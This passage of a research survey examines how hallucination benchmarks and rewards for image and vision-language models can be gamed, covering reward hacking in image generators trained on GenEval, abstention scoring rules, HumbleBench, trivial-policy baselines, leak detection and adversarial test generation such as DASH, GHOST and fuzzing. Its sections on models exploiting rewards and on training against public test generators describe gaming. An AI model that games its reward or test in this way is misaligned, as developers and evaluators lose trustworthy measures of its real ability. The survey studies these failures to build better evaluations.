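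The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation for some of the loss. With λ at 1, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0.9 + 0.1 − 1 = 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. With λ at 2, the correct answer earns −1. The right answer to a question about a car's colour should not depend on the order of the frames, yet this reward trains the model to avoid giving it. The high starting figure of 75% suggests that many of the questions were like this. Still, the share of answers that were correct and depended on the order rose from 4% to 17%, so the model seems to have learned something about time.

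The timing of the penalty also mattered. Xu took versions of the unpenalised model from before, during and after the jump and trained each for 50 more steps with λ at 1. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% in the earliest version but stayed between 78% and 88% in the latest. When λ was 1 from the start, the model first picked up the shortcut, with the share of unchanged answers reaching 89%, and later lost much of it. A developer who waits for the shortcut to appear in a benchmark may therefore need much more training to remove it. The study covers one model and one penalty, so the exact steps will probably differ elsewhere.

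### Image generators trained on their own test

Developers of image generators have gone furthest in using a benchmark as the reward. Their models do the reverse of captioning, drawing the objects listed in a prompt. *GenEval* (2023) checks the resulting images with an object detector, which counts the giraffes when the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes". Other prompts specify colours or positions.

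Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used this checker as the reward in training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. They made training prompts with GenEval's own scripts and removed any prompt that matched a test prompt, even if it listed the objects in a different order. The model's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%, compared with 84% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

They trained one version with a KL penalty and one without. The two quality measures in the table come from other learned models and use a separate set of prompts.

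| Version | GenEval (%) | Image quality (DeQA) | Predicted human preference (ImageReward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Without the penalty | 95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| With the penalty | 95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |

Both trained versions get the same GenEval score, although one produces much worse pictures. Liu and colleagues also found that the penalty did more than stop training early, since with longer training the penalised model reached the same reward and kept its quality. Gao and colleagues found no such advantage in their earlier text experiments, so the penalty's value seems to depend on the setting.

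The improvement extended beyond the training tasks. After training on 60 kinds of object, the model's score on 20 unseen kinds rose from 64% to 90%. After training with two to four objects, it drew five or six correctly 48% of the time, up from 13%. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with quite different objects and relations, its score for spatial positions nearly doubled, from 0.285 to 0.545, while its texture score fell slightly. The gains evidently came from both coupling and real learning, and only the tests other than GenEval could show how much came from each.

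GenEval has also become less accurate, even for models that never trained on it. When it was released, it agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, close to the 88% agreement between the annotators themselves. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that the original benchmark had since drifted from human judgement, with errors of up to 17.7 percentage points for current models. They attribute the drift to a fixed checker that does not work as well on newer generators, rather than to models training on the checker.

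A small audit in *EPIC* (2026) provides similar evidence. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of 227 images GenEval had marked as failures (84%) met the prompt. The audit covered only images marked as failures, so it cannot show how often GenEval passes images that don't meet the prompt.

Drift makes training on the checker riskier. If GenEval rejects many correct pictures, a model can raise its score by drawing objects in the way the detector recognises most easily, without any improvement a human viewer would notice. This could explain part of Flow-GRPO's 11-point lead over GPT-4o, although nobody has measured how much.

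Removing training prompts that duplicate test prompts does not help, since the checker stays the same. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) still trains on prompts in GenEval's format, though none overlap with the 553 test prompts. It adds the 800 prompts of GenEval 2 to its evaluation to limit the effects of optimising for one benchmark. *GenOlympiad* (2026), another new test, compared its AI judge with human answers to 365 questions and found 95.3% agreement. It also swapped in judges from another company. GenEval agreed well with people at first too, so such checks need repeating as generators change.

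Combining several rewards seems likely to limit reward hacking, because a model would have to exploit all of them at once. Hong, Kao and colleagues tested this on the image generator Janus-Pro-1B in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Training on a reward that predicts human preference produced garish, oversaturated pictures, while training on an object detector produced plain scenes with the requested objects in the middle. Training on each reward alone raised its own score but lowered some of the others. Training on both together gave steadier but smaller gains.

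Under every reward, including the combination, the model drew defects such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body fused with a bear's head. To find out why, the team assembled 202 pairs of images, each pair made for the same prompt, with one clean image and one containing such a defect. Eight existing reward models scored the clean image higher in 39% to 68% of pairs, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. The sum of two rewards will not respond to a defect, such as a third arm, if neither reward does.

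Hong and colleagues then built a reward for this one fault by tuning a prompt for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 200 images. The reward scored the clean picture higher in 80% of pairs. Adding it to the combined reward raised the realism score on WISE, a separate benchmark, from 0.48 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.60 to 0.52. The evidence for a decline is mixed, however, because every reward they tried, even those that produced extra limbs, had raised the realism score above the untrained model's 0.36.

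## Scoring rules that are harder to exploit

Many of the metrics and rewards covered so far give their best scores to unwanted behaviour, such as describing almost nothing or refusing harmless requests. A rule harder to exploit would score a model highest when it describes what is visible to it and indicates when it cannot make something out. Most research on rewarding such admissions has used text-only models.

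### Giving credit for "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this helps hallucination persist, because developers use such scores to choose models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit.

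They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstain.

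With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (misprinted as 2 in the preprint). If a model is asked "Is there a bench in the image?" and gives the bench a probability of 0.80, answering "yes" earns 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = 0.20 points on average. At 0.70, "yes" earns −0.20, so the model should say it doesn't know. It should answer "no" only if the probability of a bench is below 0.25. With *t* at 0.5 or lower, the model never gains by abstaining on a yes-or-no question, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

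The penalty does not change rankings if models never abstain. A model that always answers, with accuracy *a*, scores *a* − 3(1 − *a*) = 4*a* − 3, which ranks models in the same order as plain accuracy. Adding the penalty to POPE would therefore leave the sham methods that push answers towards "yes" ranked as high as before.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a question with a stated scoring rule an "open rubric". The prompt can describe the same incentive as a reward, with 1 point for a right answer, *t* for abstaining and 0 for an error. If the rule is hidden, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and no single level of caution suits every penalty.

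Kalai and colleagues tested a scoring rule that tells models the penalty for a wrong answer. They used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a remedy in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who selects by accuracy would reject it. When the penalty was stated, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

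*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that answer questions from a document collection. It deducts 4 points per error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 0.8, but does not disclose this penalty to the products. This measures how cautious a product is by default, whereas an open rubric measures whether a model can adjust its caution on request.

Any fixed penalty also reflects a judgement about how bad errors are. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Stating the threshold makes that judgement visible, but the benchmark's builders still have to choose the threshold.

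A heavy penalty also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the answer key. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer marked wrong may be valid but missing from the key. Wrong labels in POPE's random set limit a model with perfect vision to about 95.2% accuracy. That model would score 0.81 with a penalty of 3 but only 0.52 with a penalty of 9. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) prompted models with penalties as high as 100. A penalty of 100 would give the perfect-vision model about −3.8 on the same POPE set, far below the score of a model that refuses every question.

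### Do models follow the threshold?

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open text models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold *t* at 0.75, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, however, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 points. The wording had a large effect and the threshold had almost none, so a high abstention rate alone is poor evidence that a model abstains based on its confidence.

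Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At an untrained threshold of 0.3, it answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 0.5. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to over 90%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 it scored no better than always abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B learned more from the two-threshold training, which raised its score at the untrained 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088 points per question.

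The rule works as intended only if the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Moon separately trained three versions of OLMo 3 to state calibrated confidence, and two of them reported 29% for nearly every answer. The model was right about a third of the time, so the figure was roughly correct on average but useless for deciding which questions to answer.

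Moon also had a program, rather than the model, decide whether to answer. The program used the model's own check of each answer to estimate the probability that the answer was right, corrected that estimate with labelled examples, and applied the threshold. This guarantees that raising the threshold never produces more answers. However, at a threshold of 0.75, a correction fitted on one set of trivia questions and applied to another scored worse than always abstaining. A threshold rule thus rewards calibration, but on this evidence neither training nor an outside correction reliably produces it.

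### HumbleBench and "None of the above"

The closest large test for images is HumbleBench, which Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*. Each question has five options, the last of which is "None of the above". The test measures whether a model chooses that option when the image supports none of the other four.

The team started from 4,500 photographs with detailed labels for objects and relations. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 41,843 questions, and four team members checked each against its image. They deleted 45% and corrected 11%, which left 22,831 questions about objects, relations and attributes. "None of the above" is the right answer to 14.6% of them.

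The revised version of the paper covers 27 models. Its humility score averages the share of questions on which a model rightly chooses "none" with the share on which it rightly avoids it. The last column below, *d′*, is a standard measure of how well someone tells two cases apart, however willing they are to choose one of them:

$$d' = z(\text{rate of rightly choosing "none"}) - z(\text{rate of wrongly choosing "none"})$$

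Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The *d′* values are calculated from the published rates, and all other figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | "None" when right | "None" when wrong | Humility score | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 77.3 | 51.8 | 4.7 | 73.6 | 1.72 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 75.8 | 52.4 | 4.9 | 73.8 | 1.72 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76.0 | 34.6 | 1.6 | 66.5 | 1.76 |
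| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B) | 73.5 | 43.5 | 4.2 | 69.6 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 | 72.6 | 38.4 | 3.1 | 67.6 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 72.2 | 32.3 | 3.2 | 64.6 | 1.39 |
| Cambrian-8B | 55.6 | 65.3 | 28.6 | 68.3 | 0.96 |

Even the two Gemini models chose "none" on only about half of the questions where it was the correct answer. Five people answered a sample of the questions and chose "none" on 67.5% of those where it was correct, although each saw only eight such questions in the ordinary part of the sample.

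The humility score can rise without better discrimination. Cambrian has a higher humility score than GPT-5 because it chooses "none" far more often, but its *d′* is much lower. When Tong and colleagues prompted 20 open models to be cautious, the average humility score rose from 60.3% to 63.1%, while *d′* fell from 1.15 to 1.02. A developer who trained on the humility score could get a similar gain by making the model choose "none" more readily.

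Tong and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not automatically better at rejecting false options, noting that Qwen3-VL-235B rightly chose "none" only slightly more often than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But the larger model wrongly chose "none" half as often, and its *d′* is the highest in the table. It seems to be better at detecting questions with no correct option and to have a higher threshold for choosing "none".

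HumbleBench does not reward abstention in Kalai and colleagues' sense, because "None of the above" is itself a claim about the image. Scoring by accuracy still favours guessing. "None of the above" is correct about 15% of the time and each of the other options about 21%, so a model that cannot identify the answer scores better by guessing one of the others. A model that recognised everything perfectly but never chose "None of the above" would be 85.4% accurate, well above the best of the 27 models tested.

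### One score or two

Two numbers, hallucination and coverage, show what a model gave up for its improvement. Developers often want one number for a leaderboard, though, and reinforcement learning needs one for its reward. In *Exposing Hallucinations to Suppress Them*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2025) merge the two into HAR@β. With *r* for recall (coverage) and *q* for 1 minus the hallucination rate, which they take as the average of CHAIR-s and CHAIR-i, their scores follow the formula

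$$\text{HAR@}\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,q\,r}{\beta^2 q + r}$$

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to avoiding hallucinations.

Shi and colleagues' method adjusts a model's internal activations using a second image, generated from the model's own caption. On LLaVA-NeXT-7B, it reduced CHAIR-s by more than two thirds (22.4% to 6.6%) and CHAIR-i by about half (6.0% to 2.9%), while recall fell from 64.4% to 60.2%. HAR@1 barely registered these changes. Applying the formula with two other values of β gives different verdicts on the same captions:

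| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.805 | 0.736 | 0.678 |
| After | 0.853 | 0.738 | 0.650 |

The method clearly improves the score at β = 0.5 and clearly lowers it at β = 2. β sets the relative weight of the two errors. Differentiating the formula shows that one point of recall is worth β²*q*²/*r*² points of *q*. At β = 1, this is about 1.8 points for the original LLaVA-NeXT and 2.5 after the change. The relative weight therefore also shifts as the model changes, which few readers of a leaderboard would notice.

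A merged score can also hide mistakes. Shi and colleagues list a recall of 16.31% for instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) on LLaVA-1.5-7B, although its captions were the longest in the comparison and no other method fell below 76%. ICD's CHAIR-i is 16.3%, so someone probably copied the wrong number. The resulting HAR@1 of 0.26 makes ICD look very poor, and readers can spot the likely error only by checking the separate recall figure.

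Optimising a merged score also creates its own incentives. F1, for example, rewards guessing. Reporting two separate scores avoids fixing their relative weights, but it settles a comparison only when one model is at least as good on both. In other cases, *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) sensibly avoids calling a low share of answered questions a failure without also reporting the error rate. Li and colleagues likewise recommend several metrics over a single number for multimodal models. A developer can still train on a merged reward, as long as the published evaluation shows both parts.

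### Soft bonuses and hard gates

A reward can combine two goals by adding their scores or by making one goal a condition of the other. Suppose a model must solve a geometry problem from a diagram, with 1 point for the right answer and a bonus of up to 0.5 for reading the diagram correctly. A model that misreads the diagram but guesses the answer still earns 1 point. It would earn nothing under a hard gate, which withholds all points unless the model reads the diagram correctly.

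*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PEARL, in which GPT-4.1 writes a checklist of simple questions about the image for each training problem, such as a count or a label. The model answers the checklist five times, and training rewards it for correct answers. If every answer is wrong, PEARL skips the reasoning problem. Otherwise it multiplies the training signal from the reasoning by the average checklist score, capped at 0.5.

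The gate is therefore lenient. One correct answer in five attempts at a four-question checklist gives a score of 0.05, which is enough to open the gate at a tenth of the maximum weight. Any score of 0.5 or more gets full weight, so a model could reach full weight by guessing if the checklist had only yes-or-no questions. PEARL's answers are typically numbers or labels, which are harder to guess.

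Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, adding the parts of their method one at a time, and measured average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO reached 44.2%. Accuracy rose to 45.8% with the checklist bonus, 46.7% with changes to data filtering and the KL penalty, and 47.9% with the gate and its weighting. In a separate test, setting the bonus's weight to zero gave 44.8%, which suggests that the gate does little by itself. The results support combining the bonus and the gate, but the benchmarks measure reasoning, not hallucination.

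A strict gate also has drawbacks. A model that rarely passes it gets little to learn from, and one wrong label can cancel the reward for a good answer. This can happen with OSCAR's gate when MSCOCO's labels omit an object that is in the image.

### Scoring trivial policies before release

Before releasing a metric, benchmark builders can find some of these weaknesses with little effort by testing it on policies that require no skill. Useful examples include always answering "yes", always refusing, naming one obvious object per caption, and answering without the image. The table applies such policies to metrics covered so far.

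| Policy | Metric | Score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | POPE, F1 | 66.7% | The first LLaVA scored within two points of this |
| Always "yes" | POPE with 3 points off per error | −1.0 | LLaVA-1.5-7B: 0.48 on the random set |
| Always refuse | MMHal-Bench (0 to 6) | About 3 | LLaVA-RLHF-13B: 2.53 |
| Always refuse | SimpleQA with 3 points off per error | 0 | GPT-5 and three other leading models: below 0 |
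| Name one object | CHAIR-i | About 2% if the object is 98% certain | RLAIF-V: 3.4% |
| Noise instead of the image | HumbleBench, accuracy | 40.6% (VILA1.5) | 62.7% with the real images |

The MMHal-Bench figure assumes that the judge follows its scale, on which an uninformative answer without hallucinations scores 3. A model that always refuses would then score higher than one trained specifically to hallucinate less. The 100-question test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) is an extreme case, because abstaining is the right response to every question and a program that only prints "ABSTAIN" scores 100%. The paper presents the test as a check on whether models abstain when they should, and uses another 50 questions to look for other failures.

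A metric can still be sound when a trivial policy beats real models on it. On SimpleQA, such a result shows that the models answer too often for the stated penalty, which is what the test is meant to detect. On CHAIR-i, it shows that the score needs to be paired with a measure of coverage. For an image containing five objects, HAR@1 would give a one-object caption only 0.33, but HAR@0.5 would give it 0.55.

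With noise in place of the images, VILA1.5 still matched the original answers twice as often as random guessing would. Some of HumbleBench's answers must therefore be predictable from the text, and a model could learn to predict more of them.

Publishing these scores with the benchmark would give readers a minimum score to compare against, and later users could rerun the policies whenever the prompt, labels or judge changed. But constant policies cannot reveal every exploit. A model that fills its captions with lamp posts and other objects outside CHAIR's 80 classes would look like an ordinary model that writes detailed captions. To catch it, benchmark builders would have to train a model against the metric and have people inspect its captions.

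## Hidden, fresh and generated test sets

Even a well-designed metric gives a misleading score if the model was trained on the test items or on data that closely resembles them. Scores can also mislead when some questions about images can be answered without the image, and each of these problems needs a separate check.

### Detecting leaks

Training sets and benchmarks are often built from the same websites, as Li and colleagues point out, so test images can enter training data by accident. Evaluators can search public training data for copies of test images. Ramos and colleagues did this for OpenCLIP, which was 6 points more accurate on ImageNet images that had an identical copy in its training data. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, since images that circulate widely could also be easier to classify. When the training data are secret, evaluators can only look for signs of memorisation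 in the model's answers. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* uses MM-Detect, a method that shuffles the options of multiple-choice questions. A model that has memorised "the answer is B" does worse after the shuffle.

Test questions that only resemble the training data are harder to detect than copied ones, because there is no copy to find. Evaluators can change a feature that the test shares with the training data and see whether the score changes. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) collected photographs in which PaliGemma-3B, an open model, reported an object that was not there, and then asked about the object in 11 wordings. PaliGemma wrongly answered "yes" 71.6% of the time on average, but only 31% when the question was "Is [object] in the image?", which is close to a question from its training. A benchmark that used only this wording would make PaliGemma look far more reliable than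 it is with other wordings.

Evaluators find questions that do not need the image by removing the image or replacing it with noise. Earlier models often answered "yellow" when asked about the colour of a banana, whatever the picture showed, and a test with only yellow bananas would not reveal this. On HumbleBench, VILA1.5 kept almost half of its lead over random guessing when noise replaced the images. This can mean that the questions are easy to guess or that the model has memorised them. Giving the same text to the language model from which the vision-language model was built helps to distinguish these explanations, because both models should be able to answer a question that is easy to guess.

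MMStar's questions are meant to require the image, which addresses the last problem but does not stop later models from training on them. New test items won't be in existing training data, though they may end up in later data. OpenCHAIR generated its items from new captions without targeting any particular model's errors. More recent methods look for images on which a chosen model fails.

### DASH: searching for real photographs

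DASH finds real photographs that make a model report an absent object. For a dining table, it works as follows:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes without a dining table that might still make a model report one.
2. The simpler version, DASH-LLM, uses these descriptions as search queries. The other version, DASH-OPT, turns each into a picture with an image generator and adjusts the picture to mislead the model under test.
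3. For each query, the program retrieves 20 similar photographs from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It keeps those for which the model answers "yes" and an object detector's confidence that there is a table is below 0.1.
4. For each photograph it keeps, it retrieves 50 similar ones and applies the same filter, to check that the error is systematic.
5. It groups the remaining photographs into clusters.

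DASH-OPT adjusts its pictures by minimising

$$L = -\log p_{\text{yes}} - \log(1-p_{\text{det}})$$

where *p*<sub>yes</sub> is the probability that the model answers "yes" and *p*<sub>det</sub> is the detector's confidence that the object is present. The second term stops the optimiser from simply drawing a table. A picture without one might have a *p*<sub>yes</sub> of 0.80 and a *p*<sub>det</sub> of 0.05, for a loss of 0.27. Drawing the table might raise these to 0.99 and 0.90, but the loss would then be 2.31.

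Augustin and colleagues ran DASH on PaliGemma and two 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT models for 380 kinds of object and found more than 950,000 images in over 19,000 clusters. Some errors are easy to understand, such as reporting a cello in a photograph of sheet music. Others are stranger, such as PaliGemma reporting a leopard in pictures of beads and a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of bare mountainsides. DASH-OPT found about twice as many images as DASH-LLM for PaliGemma, and its images were further from the original descriptions.

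The images also misled models that had played no part in the search, but at very different rates. The average was 60% for a Prismatic model with a CLIP vision encoder, 18% for Qwen2-VL-72B and 11% for Llama 3.2-VL-11B. Part of the variation comes from how readily each model answers "yes", as shown by three LLaVA-NeXT models that differ only in their language model. On PaliGemma's images, the Vicuna version was wrong 46% of the time, the Mistral version 27% and the Llama version 24%. The Vicuna version also correctly affirmed the most visible objects (87%, against 83% and 81%). Calculating *d′* from these rates, as for HumbleBench, gives about 1.2 for Vicuna and 1.6 for the other two, so the Vicuna version also seems worse at distinguishing visible objects from absent ones.

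People checked 10 of PaliGemma's DASH-OPT images for each of the 380 objects. The object was visible in 5.2% of these images and its presence was debatable in 7.8%. They also checked 137 POPE questions where PaliGemma had answered "yes" but the label was "no". The object was present in 25.5% of those images, and another 22.6% were ambiguous. DASH's automatic labels were thus more accurate than POPE's where model and label disagree, and those disagreements determine a hallucination score.

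### DASH-B and the models that chose its questions

Augustin and colleagues turned part of this collection into a benchmark, DASH-B. They kept images that had also misled Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B, and two people confirmed that the object was absent. DASH-B contains 1,341 of these images, covering 70 objects, and an equal number of photographs that do contain the objects.

DASH-B is much harder than POPE. The 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 correctly answers "no" for 97.3% of the absent objects in POPE but only 40.9% of those in DASH-B. On DASH-B, InternVL2.5-26B reaches 57.3% and GPT-4o-mini, the best model tested, reaches 77.0%. Most models still recognise over 90% of the visible objects, so almost all of the difficulty comes from the absent ones.

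The selection makes some scores meaningless. Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2-VL-11B get every absent-object question wrong by construction, so the paper leaves them out of the ranking. It also misprints their rate of correct "no" answers as perfect. The paper lists the three models used in the original search but warns that their scores are biased.

This bias can be large. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10% of candidate images, and a benchmark keeps only the images on which model A failed. Model A then scores 0%. Model B scores 90% if its errors are independent of A's, and 50% if it also fails on half of those images. Models whose errors differ from A's will therefore also score higher than close relatives of A, even if they are no better overall.

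### GHOST: making the images

A search can find only existing images. In *GHOST*, Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) start with a photograph that the model describes correctly and change it until the model makes a mistake. In one example, they altered a banana's stem to look a little like the edge of a knife, and several models then reported a knife.

GHOST makes the change in the vector space of CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as comparable lists of numbers. A small network translates the CLIP vector *c* into the form that the tested model expects, so the method can calculate how the model would respond without drawing an image at every step. It adjusts *c* to minimise

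$$L = -\log p_{\text{yes}} + \lambda_1 \cos(c,t) + \lambda_2 \lVert c-c_0\rVert^2$$

Here *t* represents texts that mention the object, and *c*<sub>0</sub> is the vector of the original photograph. The first term rewards a false "yes", the second discourages adding the object itself, and the third keeps the result close to the original. Once *p*<sub>yes</sub> is high enough, an image generator redraws the photograph using the new vector. An attempt succeeds if the tested model reports the object in the redrawn image and an object detector does not.

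GHOST started from MSCOCO photographs and ten kinds of object, and succeeded on 29.9% of images for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 28.1% for LLaVA-1.6 and 32.4% for GLM-4.1V-Thinking. The paper compares this with 0.1% for DASH, but it ran DASH on only 118,000 MSCOCO images, and DASH was designed for billions. DASH also cannot alter images, so its rate depends on how many misleading photographs the collection contains.

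Images made for Qwen2.5-VL also misled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.6% of the time. To check the labels, Yazdan Parast and colleagues asked 40 people whether they could see the object. Participants answered "yes" in 13.7% of votes on the images made for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.0% on those made for LLaVA, compared with 91.2% on control images that did contain the object. Wrong labels might therefore explain some of GPT-4o's "yes" answers, but not most of them.

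The team rejected an image only if the detector's confidence was at least 0.5, a looser threshold than in DASH. In a separate test on five kinds of object, they rejected an image if any of four detectors reached that level, and GHOST still succeeded 22.7% of the time.

The evidence is weaker for attributes and relations. On questions such as whether a vase is transparent, the method changed Qwen2.5-VL's answer from "no" to "yes" in 32.2% of cases on average. No detector checked these images, and if the edit made the vase look transparent, "yes" would be the right answer.

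The synthetic images may also differ from photographs in ways that affect a model. People rated their naturalness at 3.55 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for ordinary output from the same generator, so the optimisation did little visible damage. However, the comparison did not include real photographs.

### Training on generated tests

A method that produces test images on demand can also produce training images, and both teams tried training on them. Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B on DASH images for which the right answer was "no" and on other images that contained the objects. They excluded every DASH-B image and set aside one cluster per object for validation. The table lists the results as percentages.

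| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DASH clusters set aside | 0.0 | 57.6 |
| DASH-B, absent objects | 26.4 | 45.9 |
| AMBER, existence questions | 93.2 | 95.4 |
| R-Bench, another hallucination test | 79.9 | 80.2 |
| POPE | 87.2 | 86.4 |

The starting score is zero because the clusters were selected so that every image in them had misled PaliGemma. The largest gains in points came on tests from the same pipeline. AMBER scores had little room to improve, but the error rate on that benchmark fell by about a third, so some of the learning carried over. Performance on POPE got slightly worse.

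A model trained with an earlier version of the method scored 77.7% on the held-out clusters, but its recognition rate for visible objects in the Objects365 dataset fell from 69.0% to 56.6%. When the team replaced some of the positive examples with images from the Objects365 training set, that rate rose to 73.0% and the gain on the clusters shrank to the figure in the table. Some of the earlier model's higher score evidently came from answering "no" more often.

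The DASH-B result is also uncertain because the paper gives two baselines for PaliGemma. In the fine-tuning comparison, the original model recognises 86.4% of visible objects and the fine-tuned model recognises 90.0%. In the main benchmark results, the original model recognises 97.7%. If that baseline is correct, training lowered recognition, and overall accuracy rose by 6 points instead of 11.6.

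Yazdan Parast and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 synthetic images, half of which contained the object in question. Because the images for both answers were synthetic, the model could not learn to answer "no" whenever a picture looked synthetic. Its score on POPE's random set rose from 88.7% to 93.2%, while its general question answering hardly changed. But the team trained several configurations and chose the one with the best POPE score. The training questions also shared POPE's yes-or-no format and used objects from MSCOCO, so the POPE gain is not an independent test of the method. On CHAIR, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 3.8% to 2.9%, a difference of nine captions in 1,000, which could be chance.

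At about 10 seconds per attempt and a 30% success rate, generating the 1,500 misleading images for this experiment would take roughly 14 hours on one graphics processor. The GHOST code is public, so a developer could train a model on its output before the model is tested with it. New GHOST images would then measure how well the model handles the kinds of misleading images GHOST produces. An evaluator could reduce this problem by using different objects and source photographs, or a different generator.

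### Fuzzing existing questions

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where one program feeds altered inputs to another until the second one fails. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 2,170 questions about images, drawn mostly from existing benchmarks. The fuzzer can surround a question with irrelevant text, mention a false interpretation and then deny it, or cite an invented authority. It can also add stickers to an image's border, supply several altered copies of the image, or change its visual style.

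Mutations can be combined at different strengths, which gives far too many combinations to test in full. For each type of question, the faster of two search methods draws up 1,024 combinations and tries each on four items. It then makes 16 further trials, each time choosing the combination with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(t+1)}{n}}$$

where μ̂ is the average hallucination score so far, *n* is the number of times the search has tried that combination, *t* counts the trials and *c* sets how much to favour combinations with few trials. Finally, it tests the best three on a fifth of the questions and keeps the winner.

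Four items provide little evidence for choosing between combinations. If every combination caused hallucinations on 36.5% of items, about 18 of the 1,024 would cause them on all of their first four items by chance. The final test on more questions corrects some of this, but the search could easily miss the most effective combinations.

Fuzzing raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 29.8% to 36.5% and that of GPT-5.2 from 28.2% to 34.2%. Poorer use of the image may not explain the whole increase. The average prompt became almost 17 times as long, and Zhou and colleagues note that longer prompts lead to longer answers, which offer more chances for an error. Their main metric can also count a single unsupported fragment against an otherwise good answer, and it agreed with human verdicts 74% of the time.

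The labels stay correct only if a mutation does not change the right answer. Adding irrelevant text is usually safe, but flipping an image swaps left and right, and cropping can remove the object the question asks about. The fuzzer deals with this by telling the model which copy of the image to use, so an error may come from misunderstanding that instruction. Human annotators checked the original questions, but the mutated versions need separate checks.

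Fuzzing can keep producing variants after a model has learned the originals. The faster search takes under 40 minutes on eight processors, so it is practical to repeat for each new model. But if each model gets its own variants, the scores come from different tests and are hard to compare.

### What a hidden test withholds

Li and colleagues recommend keeping part of a benchmark confidential and refreshing its content periodically. The simplest approach is to hide only the answers. Developers download the images and questions, run their own models and send in the output for scoring. This does little to protect a hallucination test, because anyone can look at a photograph and see whether it contains a bench.

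If the images are secret too, the organiser has to run the model. It can run an open model on its own computers. A closed model runs on its provider's servers, so the organiser has to send the images there and rely on the provider not to train on them. Even if no image leaks, developers who submit repeatedly can learn about a hidden test from their scores.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses such a test, with 544 prompts that most people find easy, in families of four similar questions. The team, all from Google, published 112 prompts and kept 432 private. But it ran all 544 on closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so sent the private questions to two other companies' models. It also sent the reference answers for at least 273 of the private questions to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which it used to analyse the models' mistakes.

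Secrecy also makes wrong answers harder to correct, because nobody outside the organising team can check a private question. Neuhaus and Hein could repair POPE's labels only because the images and labels were public. Outsiders have likewise found errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from it had an incorrect or unphysical reference answer, and that the reviewers notified the organisers.

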